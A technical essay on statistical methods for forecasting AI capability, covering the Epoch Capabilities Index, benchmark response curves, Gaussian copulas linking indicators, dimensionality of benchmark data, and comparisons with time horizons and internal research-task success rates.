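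Determining the slope would be hard even with a second connecting model. A model with 62% on the old benchmark would score 8% on the new one if the slope is 1 and 3% if it is 2, and ordinary noise could hide that difference. The researchers therefore left out AI models with fewer than four benchmark scores, as the ECI does. They still think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them and most scores lay on the flat part of the curve.

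The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same number to every C and D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. The paper sets both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, as Epoch AI explains. These two models scored 1.81 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, so one unit is roughly 24 ECI points.

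Because the program fits all models and benchmarks together, new data can shift a model's score even when its own results have not changed. A forecast of a future ECI value should specify the version of the index or predict the difference from a named model's score. *The Price of Intelligence* limits these shifts by fitting ten anchor benchmarks, which have scores from both before and after July 2024, and then holding their parameters fixed. This prevents new benchmarks with few results from distorting the scale, but any defect in the anchors affects all the other estimates.

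The single score predicts most benchmark results fairly well. The average R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Individual results can still differ a lot from the predictions. In Epoch AI's data, one setting of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same ECI as DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3, about 138, but the three scored 36%, 53% and 56% on OTIS Mock AIME. Some of these differences vary systematically by developer, which is the main reason to consider statistical models that give each AI model several ability scores.

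### Comparison with time horizons

The Rosetta Stone researchers also compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons. They chose about 60% of the AI models with both measurements at random, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and used the rest for validation. They reported an R² of 0.85 and the following conversion, with the horizon in minutes:

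time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, gets a horizon of just under 4 minutes, and GPT-5, at 2.65, gets about 3 hours. The horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points. This is close to the rough figure of 5 points per doubling that Epoch AI gave when the ECI launched.

GPQA Diamond alone gave an R² of 0.75. Of the 38 benchmarks, 18 had at least five models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. Combining benchmarks therefore seems to predict time horizons better than a typical single benchmark does.

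The result is weaker evidence for forecasting. The researchers chose the validation models at random from the same period as the models used to fit the line, so the test does not show whether the line holds for later systems. Both measures also rose steadily over that period, so they could be strongly correlated overall even if they were only weakly related among models released at the same time.

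### From a capability score to a copula

Taking logits of both sides of the formula gives logit(score) = α(C − D). If capability has a normal distribution, the pass rate is logit-normal, as in the illustrative forecast. Real scores also include noise, and *The Price of Intelligence* adds a normal error to this equation. A forecaster can use the same form for other indicators. With capability rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the latent value of indicator j is

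Zⱼ = λⱼ × C + √(1 − λⱼ²) × Eⱼ

This is the one-factor version of the model that Murray and colleagues use. Each indicator has a loading λⱼ and its own noise Eⱼ. The model implies a Gaussian copula in which the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings.

Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for the pass rate, 0.8 for the rating and 0.6 for compute. The correlations are 0.72 between pass rate and rating, 0.54 between pass rate and compute, and 0.48 between rating and compute. The earlier formula for three indicators extends to unequal correlations by adding up the three arcsines:

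P(all three above their medians) = 1/8 + (arcsin 0.72 + arcsin 0.54 + arcsin 0.48) / (4π) = 0.27

A strong assumption of the model is that compute is related to the other indicators only through capability. Someone who already knew the capability exactly would learn nothing about the other indicators from the compute figure. Otherwise, if compute turns out to be one standard deviation above its median, expected capability rises by 0.6 standard deviations, which raises the latent pass rate by 0.54 and the latent rating by 0.48. The median pass rate then goes from 60% to 70%, and the chance of a rating of level 4 or above goes from 50% to 71%.

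Compute adds little information about capability once a precise benchmark result is known. Knowing the pass rate reduces the standard deviation of capability from 1 to 0.44, and knowing compute as well reduces it only slightly further, to 0.41. Compute is therefore most useful in this model before anyone has tested the system.

Data on three indicators cannot test whether one factor is enough, because three loadings can reproduce almost any set of three positive correlations. For example, the pass rate's loading is √(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = 0.9. With four indicators there are six correlations but still only one loading each, so the correlations have to satisfy

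r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

If these products clearly differ, a single capability cannot account for all the dependence.

### Where the index departs from the copula

The original ECI method estimates a separate C for each AI model without assuming that these values follow any particular distribution. Its penalty on large parameters works somewhat like a weak normal prior, but it does not describe how likely a future system is to reach a given capability. The index therefore provides only the relation between capability and benchmark scores, and a forecaster has to add the distribution of capability on the forecast date.

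The noise is different too. Least squares on raw scores weights a miss of five percentage points the same at every score, but on the logit scale that miss is much larger near 0% or 100%. For a Gaussian copula, it is better to estimate the noise on the logit scale, as *The Price of Intelligence* does.

Mixing AI models of different ages is another problem. *The Price of Intelligence* estimates that true capability has a variance of 0.825 across all models, but only 0.275, about a third as much, among models that first appeared in its price data in the same month. If the noise in each indicator stays the same, the loadings and correlations must be smaller among models from the same month.

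| Pair of indicators | Correlation across all models | Correlation if the variance of capability is a third as large |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate and rating | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Pass rate and compute | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Rating and compute | 0.48 | 0.24 |

With the smaller correlations, the chance that all three indicators exceed their medians falls from 27% to 21%. The more relevant column depends on how uncertain the forecaster is about capability on the chosen date. If that uncertainty is small compared with the differences in capability between models released over several years, a correlation calculated from those models is too high for the forecast.

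### Adding expert ratings

An ordered-probit rating fits easily into the one-factor model. The probability of each level follows from the polyserial formula, with capability in place of compute and the loading in place of the correlation. With a loading of 0.8 and a cut point of 0 between levels 3 and 4, a system one standard deviation above average in capability has a 91% chance of level 4 or above. The formula assumes that raters respond to the same general capability that raises benchmark scores. This may be reasonable for problem solving but is doubtful for social interaction or robotics, which text-based benchmarks hardly measure. The formula also assumes that the cut points stay fixed, so if a panel became stricter as AI improved, capability would appear to rise more slowly.

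The errors in ratings also have to be independent of the errors in benchmark scores. The OECD's ratings probably don't meet this condition, since the expert group relied on benchmarks where they existed. If a benchmark's scores were too high because models had seen the questions in training, the ratings based on it would be too high as well. Treating the scores and ratings as separate evidence would count the same error twice.

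The OECD's ratings cover only one date, so they can't determine the loadings. A panel could provide suitable data by rating several dozen AI models that already have ECI scores, preferably without seeing the scores.

### Adding training compute

A forecaster could treat compute as one more noisy sign of capability, but compute is also one of its causes. The Rosetta Stone researchers modelled it as a cause after they had estimated the capabilities:

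C = k × ln(F) + b

F is the training compute in FLOP, k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared models within three Llama families, each trained with a single recipe. They found that k was 0.18 for the first family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Training with ten times as much compute therefore adds between 0.28 and 0.46 units of capability, or about 7 to 11 ECI points. Each family had only four models, and the researchers could not explain why k was so much lower for Llama 3.1.

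The value of b rises over time. At fixed compute, capability improved by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). On the central estimates, two years of better methods add more capability than a tenfold increase in compute. A one-factor model that pools several years of data without allowing for this rise would attribute some of the gain from better methods to compute.

These numbers give a rough estimate of the loading for compute. In the illustrative forecast, compute has a standard deviation of 0.4 in log₁₀, or 0.92 in natural logs. Multiplying by the average k of 0.168 gives 0.15 units of capability. If 0.1 to 0.5 units a year is roughly a 95% interval for the growth of b, the standard deviation of b is about 0.2 after two years. The total standard deviation of capability is √(0.15² + 0.2²) = 0.25, so the loading for compute is about 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. The lowest and highest values of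 k give loadings of 0.48 and 0.68.

This calculation assumes that developers with more compute don't also have better methods. They quite possibly do, since the companies that can afford the largest training runs also employ many researchers. Compute would then have a higher loading, because a large run would also be a sign of good methods. This part of the analysis excludes distilled models, because a model trained on the outputs of a larger one can be highly capable with little training compute of its own.

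The joint distribution is the same whether compute causes capability or is only a sign of it, as long as the correlations are the same. But predicting the effect of a policy, such as a limit on training runs, requires knowing which is true. If compute is treated as a sign of capability and used to estimate it, a later finding that capability rises with compute is also partly circular. Keeping compute out of the ECI avoids this.

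### The Bayesian version of the index

The original paper's error bars show how far the program had to move an AI model's capability to increase the fitting error by 5%. They do not give the probability that the true value lies inside them. The ECI's intervals came from bootstrapping, which refits the index many times to resampled data. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Emilia Álvarez and Barry, 4 November 2026) introduced a Bayesian version. Álvarez and Barry say its advantages are better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare AI models directly.

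A Bayesian model of this kind gives a joint posterior distribution for all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, from which a computer can draw thousands of complete sets of values. The share of draws in which one AI model has a higher capability value than another is the probability that it is more capable, given the data and the assumptions.

Separate intervals for two models' scores do not give the probability that one model is more capable than the other. In September 2026, before the revision, Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page listed an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Suppose, for illustration, that each score has a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent, there is a 76% chance that the model with the higher score is more capable. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the chance is 94%. High correlations are plausible when two models were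 tested on the same benchmarks, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty moves both scores in the same direction.

A normal prior on capability would bring the index closer to the one-factor copula, since the statistical model would then assume a distribution for C. That distribution would still describe AI models from many different dates, so it could not replace a forecast for one date. The prior matters most for new AI models with only a few scores, which are often the ones forecasters care about. A change of method can also move the scores, so a forecaster should check that the 166 in September and the later record of 174 come from the same version of the index before treating the rise as progress.

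*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) was posted two weeks after the revision. Clipping replaces a perfect score with a slightly lower one. Methods that use logits need it because the logit of 100% is infinite, but the replacement value is somewhat arbitrary. The logit of 99% is 4.6, and the logit of 99.9% is 6.9. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, the difference is 2.3 units of capability, more than twice the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the Rosetta Stone scale. Perfect scores are most common among the strongest systems.

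Modelling the number of correct answers with a binomial distribution, instead of using logits, would avoid the arbitrary choice. A system with a true success rate of 98% has a 42% chance of solving all 43 problems on a test, and one with a rate of 99.9% has a 96% chance. A perfect score is therefore only weak evidence for the higher rate, and a binomial model would weight it accordingly. However, the model requires the number of questions on every benchmark and assumes that the questions are similar and independent.

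Clipping sometimes has little effect. *The Price of Intelligence* moves scores of exactly 0% or 100% inward by 0.1 percentage points, and halving this amount changed its main result only from 0.50 to 0.49. That result is a rate of price decline across many AI models, so it depends much less on a few perfect scores than the ranking of the top systems does.

Work on a Bayesian index began before the November revision. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), dated to the summer, rebuilds Barry's earlier Bayesian version in PyMC, a programming library for Bayesian statistics, and extends it to four abilities.

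### Carrying the error into later calculations

An estimated capability score often becomes an input to another analysis, such as a correlation with compute, where an imprecise score can cause errors. *The Price of Intelligence*, for example, uses estimated capability to adjust for quality when measuring how fast the price of AI fell. The standard errors of its capability estimates have a median of 0.135 but range from 0.033 to 3.337, so the scores are precise for some models and almost uninformative for others.

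The November 2026 revision of the paper handles these errors in three ways:

- The point-estimate method treats every estimated capability as exact.
- The plausible-values method draws 20 possible capabilities for each AI model, repeats the whole calculation with each set of draws, and combines the results.
- Regression calibration moves each estimate towards the average of a comparison group, with larger moves for less precise estimates.

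Regression calibration moves each capability estimate toward the group average. The share of the estimate's original distance from the average that remains is τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ² is the variance of true capability in the group and s is the estimate's standard error. When τ² is 0.275, 94% of the distance is left for an estimate with a standard error of 0.135, but 22% for one with a standard error of 1.

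| Treatment of error | Annual fall in log price, all ten anchor benchmarks | 95% interval | Annual fall without six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 | 0.11 to 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.43 to 1.07 | 0.35 |
| Point estimates | 0.89 | 0.59 to 1.19 | 0.38 |

With all ten anchors, the price falls by about 40% a year using plausible values and 59% using point estimates. Both figures come from the same data and capability model.

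Plausible values give the lowest figure partly because the draws use benchmark scores but not prices. This adds random variation to each model's capability that is unrelated to its price, so the relation between capability and price looks weaker. The median estimate of the relation was 61% as strong as with point estimates. Point estimates are also flawed, because they ignore measurement error. The paper leaves open which of the three treatments is right for this data.

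A forecaster who correlates ECI scores with compute could make the same mistake by replacing each score with a random draw around it to represent the uncertainty. Suppose true capability has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with compute, and each score has a standard error of 0.5. The correlation between the scores and compute is then 0.54. With the random draws, it drops to 0.49.

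The better approach is to estimate capability and its relation to compute in a single model, so that every draw of capability is conditioned on the system's compute. Hoff's algorithm does this for latent values in a Gaussian copula. But a wrong assumption about compute can then distort the capability scores.

### Does the scale need a natural unit?

Critics of capability indices object that their scales have no natural unit. It is unclear what would make two gains of 10 ECI points equal amounts of capability, in the way that any two kilograms are equal amounts of mass. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but acknowledges that other quantities of interest may not be linear in the index. Benchmark scores alone cannot confirm that the two gains are equal, because one could stretch the upper part of the capability scale, reshape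 the benchmark curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The spacing comes from assuming that all benchmark curves have the same S shape and differ only in position and slope.

Time horizons show how much the choice of scale can affect impressions of progress. If 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a 5-point gain can mean an increase from 2 minutes to 4 or from 8 hours to 16. Steady growth in ECI would then appear as exponential growth in time horizons.

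Changing only the zero point and unit of a capability scale, as the ECI does with the Rosetta Stone scale, doesn't affect comparisons between gains. The coefficients in any later regression adjust to compensate, so the scale's zero point and unit don't affect the price index in *The Price of Intelligence*.

Stretching the capability scale unevenly preserves the ranking of AI models and the copula between indicators, because a copula uses only percentiles. It also preserves the predicted benchmark scores if the curves relating capability to scores change to match. A forecaster can therefore choose the scale on which capability has a normal distribution. The one-factor model still depends on the substantive assumption that, on this scale, every indicator's latent value is a straight-line function of capability plus normal noise.

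The choice of capability scale can change forecasts, however. Suppose capability was 1, 2 and 3 in three successive years. One forecaster adds the latest gain again and predicts 4 for next year. Another uses the exponential of capability, which gives 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 for the same years. Adding the latest gain of 12.7 gives 32.8, which is 3.5 on the original scale. For a benchmark with difficulty 4 and slope 2, the first forecaster predicts a score of 50% and the second predicts 26%. Both extend a straight line, but on different scales. They would agree only if one of them converted the other's trend to their own scale.

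The spacing between scores can also be fragile in practice. *The Price of Intelligence* found signs that test questions from six of its ten anchor benchmarks may have leaked into training data (contamination). Removing those six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of AI models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scores, but the annual fall in price, calculated using point estimates, dropped from 0.89 to 0.38. Two versions of an index can therefore rank models almost identically and still lead to very different answers to questions that depend on the size of the gains. It is safer to state forecasts as pass rates, rating levels or time horizons, and to check whether they change when the trend is fitted on a different capability scale.

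## How many dimensions does AI capability need?

A one-factor model usually makes indicators that need different abilities look more closely related than they are. But each extra dimension adds loadings to estimate, so the right number also depends on how much data there is.

### How far benchmarks agree

Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same AI models. The median rank correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. One paragraph of Epoch AI's explanation swaps the last two figures, but Epoch AI also writes that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them, so the same-category figure must be the higher one.

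In a Gaussian copula, a rank correlation of ρ corresponds to a latent correlation of 2 × sin(πρ/6), so these two figures become 0.80 and 0.70. Two benchmarks would both exceed their medians 40% of the time if they belong to the same category and 37% of the time if they don't, so ignoring the categories makes little difference when forecasting typical outcomes on two benchmarks.

The correlations are less reliable than they look. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and with five models, two unrelated benchmarks have a 12% chance of reaching a rank correlation of 0.7 or more. A wide range of release dates can also raise correlations. METR's time horizons in this data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings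 can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of the agreement is associated with release date. The data come from a leaderboard run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, which tests every model with the same harness. They cover 96 configurations, each an AI model at a particular effort setting, and every configuration has scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of these are economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools.

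When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, which is the variation that the benchmarks share. (A one-factor model would account for all of it by definition.) Zhu then regressed every benchmark on release date and repeated the analysis on what was left, and the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of this drop, 14.9 percentage points, is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7. With one row per AI model instead of one per effort setting, the drop was 24.1 points.

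Adjusting for training compute as well as date did not lower the share further. In a subsample of 58 configurations with a compute estimate, the share fell by 16.5 points after adjusting for date alone, but by only 9.3 points after adjusting for both. Zhu suggests this is probably because later models are also larger, so date and compute overlap in the variation they explain. With 58 configurations, noise could also produce a difference this large.

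A forecast for a fixed date needs correlations without the shared upward trend, but Zhu's adjustment goes a little too far because it also removes real progress that happened to correlate with the date. An earlier study by Kearns, which Zhu used as a template, adjusted scores for model scale instead of date, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. With that drop, the chance that three indicators all exceed their medians would fall from 29% to 24%.

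### Why two tests of dimensionality disagree

Zhu tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct. One was a structural test of whether they form a separate factor. Zhu had decided beforehand to use parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than a factor in random data of the same size usually would. The analysis kept only one factor, both before and after the adjustment for date, so the economic benchmarks failed this test.

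The predictive test left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance. Three factors explained 81%, which reduces the squared prediction error by about a sixth. The 95% interval for the improvement excludes zero, and two, four or five factors also beat the average. The test therefore supports using more than one dimension with linear prediction methods, but the single average did better with methods based on decision trees, which predicted the economic benchmarks less well.

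The two results are compatible because the tests have very different standards. The variances of twelve standardised benchmarks add up to 12, and the first factor accounts for 9.53 of that before the adjustment for date. A second factor would need 1.57 of the remaining 2.47 to pass parallel analysis, but the observed value was 0.91. A real but modest second ability can easily fall short of that threshold and still improve predictions.

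The extra factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones, so they don't seem to represent a special economic ability. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, the economic benchmarks loaded mainly on one of them, but the factors correlated with each other at around 0.7.

Other studies have reached different counts. In Zhu's review, a study of 29 language models found three factors, and a study of 60 found eight using a more permissive rule for keeping factors. Predictive tests seem more useful for forecasting than any of these rules, because a forecaster needs good predictions more than a correct count of distinct abilities. However, Zhu's test predicts scores on other benchmarks for systems from the same snapshot, so it doesn't directly measure how well the predictions would hold for later systems.

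### A model with four abilities

The four-axis version of the Bayesian ECI comes from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, whose researchers had put human baselines on the same scale as AI models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. No single index can produce both orderings. The lab's model therefore gives every test-taker, human or AI, four abilities:

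expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

The θs are the test-taker's abilities, and the a's are the benchmark's loadings, which are all positive. As in the IRT formula for a single ability, b is the difficulty and c is the guessing floor, which the researchers fixed in advance for each benchmark. Observed scores vary around the expected score according to a beta distribution, with a separate noise level for each benchmark. The formula has no ceiling parameter, so if faulty questions hold scores down, the benchmark will look harder than it is.

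Because the abilities are added together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. For example, on a benchmark with two loadings of 1, two loadings of 0, a difficulty of 2 and no guessing, a system with relevant abilities of 3 and 0 scores 73%, the same as one with 1.5 and 1.5. If the benchmark instead required both abilities at once, with a difficulty of 1 for each, the expected score would be a product of two logistic curves. The lopsided system would score 24% and the balanced one 39%. The researchers tried such a product, but the calculation did not converge. A mixture of the two approaches converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. Adding the abilities may be a weakness for long tasks, where one missing skill can ruin the result.

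The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most purely:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP chemistry and biology, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
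| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ, AI2's ARC | Unmeasured |

Nobody had tested models from after mid-2024 on the eight benchmarks that best define the legacy question answering axis. The axis may therefore reflect when people used a benchmark as much as what the benchmark measures, and the researchers left this axis out of their forecasts.

Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score. The average test-taker has about six scores, from which the statistical model must estimate four abilities. At first, repeated runs of the program produced two different sets of axes, so the researchers added two assumptions about order.

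The first assumption is a strict ordering of the human groups. A domain expert must be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee at least as good as any of its members. With this assumption alone, the runs still disagreed on the axes. The researchers then added a looser assumption that each new release in a model family, such as Claude Opus, tends to improve on the last, and by more if more time has passed. All the runs then agreed on the axes, but with three axes and the same assumptions, they disagreed again.

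The assumption about model families affects forecasts because even if nobody has tested a new model on some ability, its estimated ability will probably be higher than its predecessor's. A trend fitted to these estimates therefore partly reflects the assumption. The assumption can also make abilities appear to rise together more reliably than the scores show.

The four-axis model predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis model, by about 1,000 (with an uncertainty of 33) on what appears to be a log-likelihood scale. It beat a four-axis model without the ordering assumptions by 107 (with an uncertainty of 18). However, some of the large gain over one axis must come from the human test-takers, whose scores had motivated the extra axes, and a joint forecast of AI indicators doesn't need to explain why people find puzzles easy. The test also held out individual scores, so the model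 could use other scores from the same period to predict them. The researchers have not yet fitted the model to an old snapshot and checked it against later releases.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs converged to a second solution. It has the same axes and fits the scores equally well, but it places the human groups and 18 older or small AI models differently. Compared with the main solution, the human groups are on average 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis and 0.7 units higher on fluid intelligence.

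| | Main solution (six runs) | Second solution (four runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | AI passes committees of domain experts by mid-2027 | AI passes every human group soon |
| Fluid intelligence | AI is probably above average people, reaches domain experts by spring 2027 and passes top performers by mid-2028 | AI is still below average people |

The split between the two solutions moves the forecast dates by a few months to several years. Runs can't cross from one solution to the other, so their starting points determine where they end up, and the six-to-four count doesn't give the main solution a 60% probability. Forecasts should show both sets of dates. The frontier models stay in nearly the same place in both solutions, so the split affects forecasts of AI scores much less than forecasts of when AI will overtake people.

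### Do benchmark scores track work inside companies?

All twelve of Zhu's benchmarks are tests, including the economic ones. AI companies recently began publishing how often their agents succeed at tasks that their own researchers assign. The most detailed figures appear in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

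Benchmark scores rose over the same period. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, or about 9.6 points in seven months. If the time horizon doubles with every five points, it should have grown 3.8-fold in that time.

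The table below gives a rough comparison based on a straight line through the two groups' success rates on the logit scale for each month. The groups' positions on the line are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their task ranges.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.6-fold |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
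| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

On this estimate, the benchmark trend matches progress at a low success rate but greatly overstates progress at a high one. The last row is uncertain because it extends the line far below two hours, where these figures contain no data. It is also sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If one task in ten fails because of unclear instructions or broken tools, the October 80% length for the remaining tasks is 26 minutes instead of 16.

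Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reaches a similar figure from more detailed data. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and tool errors. Converting ECI scores into METR-style horizons gives horizons 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate and 41 times as long as the Google estimate. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend would predict.

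Part of the gap may come from how people measure task length. METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam reports estimates that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten would shrink the two gaps to about 3 and 4. This can explain a constant gap, but not a growing one unless the tasks or the people also changed.

The tasks that researchers delegate may well have changed. OpenAI warns that researchers' choices about what to delegate may account for part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The success rates exaggerate progress if researchers have learned which tasks suit the agents, but understate it if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve. In the second case, Naam's slow growth may partly reflect the harder tasks.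 The definition of success matters too, because benchmark runs normally allow no human intervention. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

METR's November report on Anthropic is the strongest evidence against treating short horizons as a sign of slow progress, although it predates Naam's post. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that is right, agents can speed up research considerably without being reliable on long tasks, for instance because researchers check their work and run many agents at once. However, METR measured the acceleration with scores on well-specified tests, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should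 they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The report therefore counters the suggestion that AI is of little use in research, but it doesn't show that performance on real tasks keeps pace with benchmark scores.

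Both sides may be averaging over work too varied for one number to describe. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for inference systems, which run finished models. On the logit scale, this difference is more than twice the gain on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October, although task length may account for some of the difference. METR (2026) had warned in January that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. A 33-fold gap between benchmarks and company research is within the range of differences METR found between domains.

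The gap could plausibly persist because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America explains that the method is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. In METR's updated tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If training keeps favouring tasks with checkable answers, scores on benchmarks made of such tasks will keep rising faster than the rest.

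### What the number of dimensions does to a forecast

A joint forecast that includes both benchmarks and measured work could model a separate ability for each, with a correlation φ between the two abilities. A one-factor model sets φ to 1. Suppose a pass rate has a loading of 0.9 on benchmark ability, and a success rate for real tasks has a loading of 0.8 on work ability. The latent correlation between the two indicators is then 0.9 × 0.8 × φ.

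| φ | Correlation between the indicators | Both above their medians | Work above its median if the pass rate is one standard deviation high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 38% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 33% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 30% | 62% |

The value of 0.7 is similar to the correlations between Zhu's factors, but those all came from benchmarks, so the link with real work could be weaker. The number of dimensions affects how forecasters update on new results more than it affects the joint probability. A forecaster who uses one dimension and sees an unexpectedly high benchmark score will be too confident that useful work has advanced as well.

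Estimating φ would require measuring many systems on both. An observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.64 with 96 systems, but from −0.41 to 0.91 with seven, which rules out almost nothing. OpenAI's figures are monthly success rates for whatever agents and tasks its researchers happened to use, so they aren't in the form this estimate needs.

The relation between perplexity and benchmark scores can also change after someone has estimated it. According to thezvi, OpenAI's perplexity figures began improving again with GPT-5.3 after their long standstill, and had improved greatly by GPT-6.2. A model fitted to the standstill would have shown almost no link between the two measures, just before they started to improve together.

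Benchmark data alone seem to support at most about one general factor plus one or two weaker ones, and a forecaster can check whether the weaker ones are worth including by testing whether they improve predictions of held-out scores. Estimating four abilities requires strong assumptions, and even then the results are mixed. Measured work should have a separate dimension despite the lack of data, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that φ is 1. Companies could make φ much easier to estimate by running each new model on a fixed sample of past internal tasks and publishing the success rates next to its benchmark scores.

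## How is a joint forecast carried forward in time?

The correlations estimated so far mostly describe how indicators vary across existing systems, but a forecast for a future date requires the correlations between forecast errors. The two sets of correlations can be very different, because almost every AI indicator has risen over time.

### Correlation that comes from the trend

Suppose two indicators each rise by one unit a year for five years, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.3. The steady rise has a variance of 5²/12, or 2.08, and the noise adds 0.09. The correlation between the indicators is therefore 2.08/2.17, or 0.96, although their deviations from trend are unrelated. If the noise in one indicator were exactly opposite to the noise in the other, the correlation would still be 0.92. So a high correlation across several years of systems is very little evidence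 of whether the two indicators will beat their forecasts together.

A forecaster who knew both trends exactly but used a correlation of 0.96 in a Gaussian copula would give a 45% chance that both indicators exceed their medians next year, when the correct probability is 25%.

Subtracting each indicator's trend before calculating the correlation, as Zhu did with release dates, solves part of the problem. It leaves out errors in the growth rates themselves. Write the value of indicator j on its latent scale, h years from now, as

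Xⱼ(h) = Xⱼ(0) + gⱼ × h + Dⱼ(h)

where gⱼ is the growth rate and Dⱼ(h) is the deviation from trend. If the growth rates and the deviations are independent of each other, the covariance between two forecast errors is

h² × Cov(g₁, g₂) + Cov(D₁(h), D₂(h))

An error of 0.2 per year in a growth rate makes the forecast wrong by 0.2 after one year and by 0.8 after four, so growth-rate error tends to dominate long forecasts. It is also harder to estimate than the deviations from trend. A dataset of 60 systems gives 60 deviations per indicator, but only one growth rate per indicator if progress was steady throughout. Estimating a correlation between growth rates therefore requires either several periods with different rates or judgement.

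### From inputs to scores

A forecaster also has to choose which variable to project into the future. The most direct method is to project training compute, then read the score from a curve fitted to past systems.

In 2024 Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found one reason why predicting benchmark accuracy from compute often worked badly. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test is calculated in several steps from the probabilities that a language model gives to the possible answers, and each step weakens the relationship with compute. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% gets the question right if the three wrong answers have 20% each, but gets it wrong if one of them has 50%. Accuracy can therefore change irregularly even when the probability of the right answer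 rises smoothly with compute.

That explanation applies to multiple-choice tests of models before the later stages of training. Many newer benchmarks are not multiple-choice, but the direct route is still limited because some compute figures are missing and initial training compute does not capture all gains.

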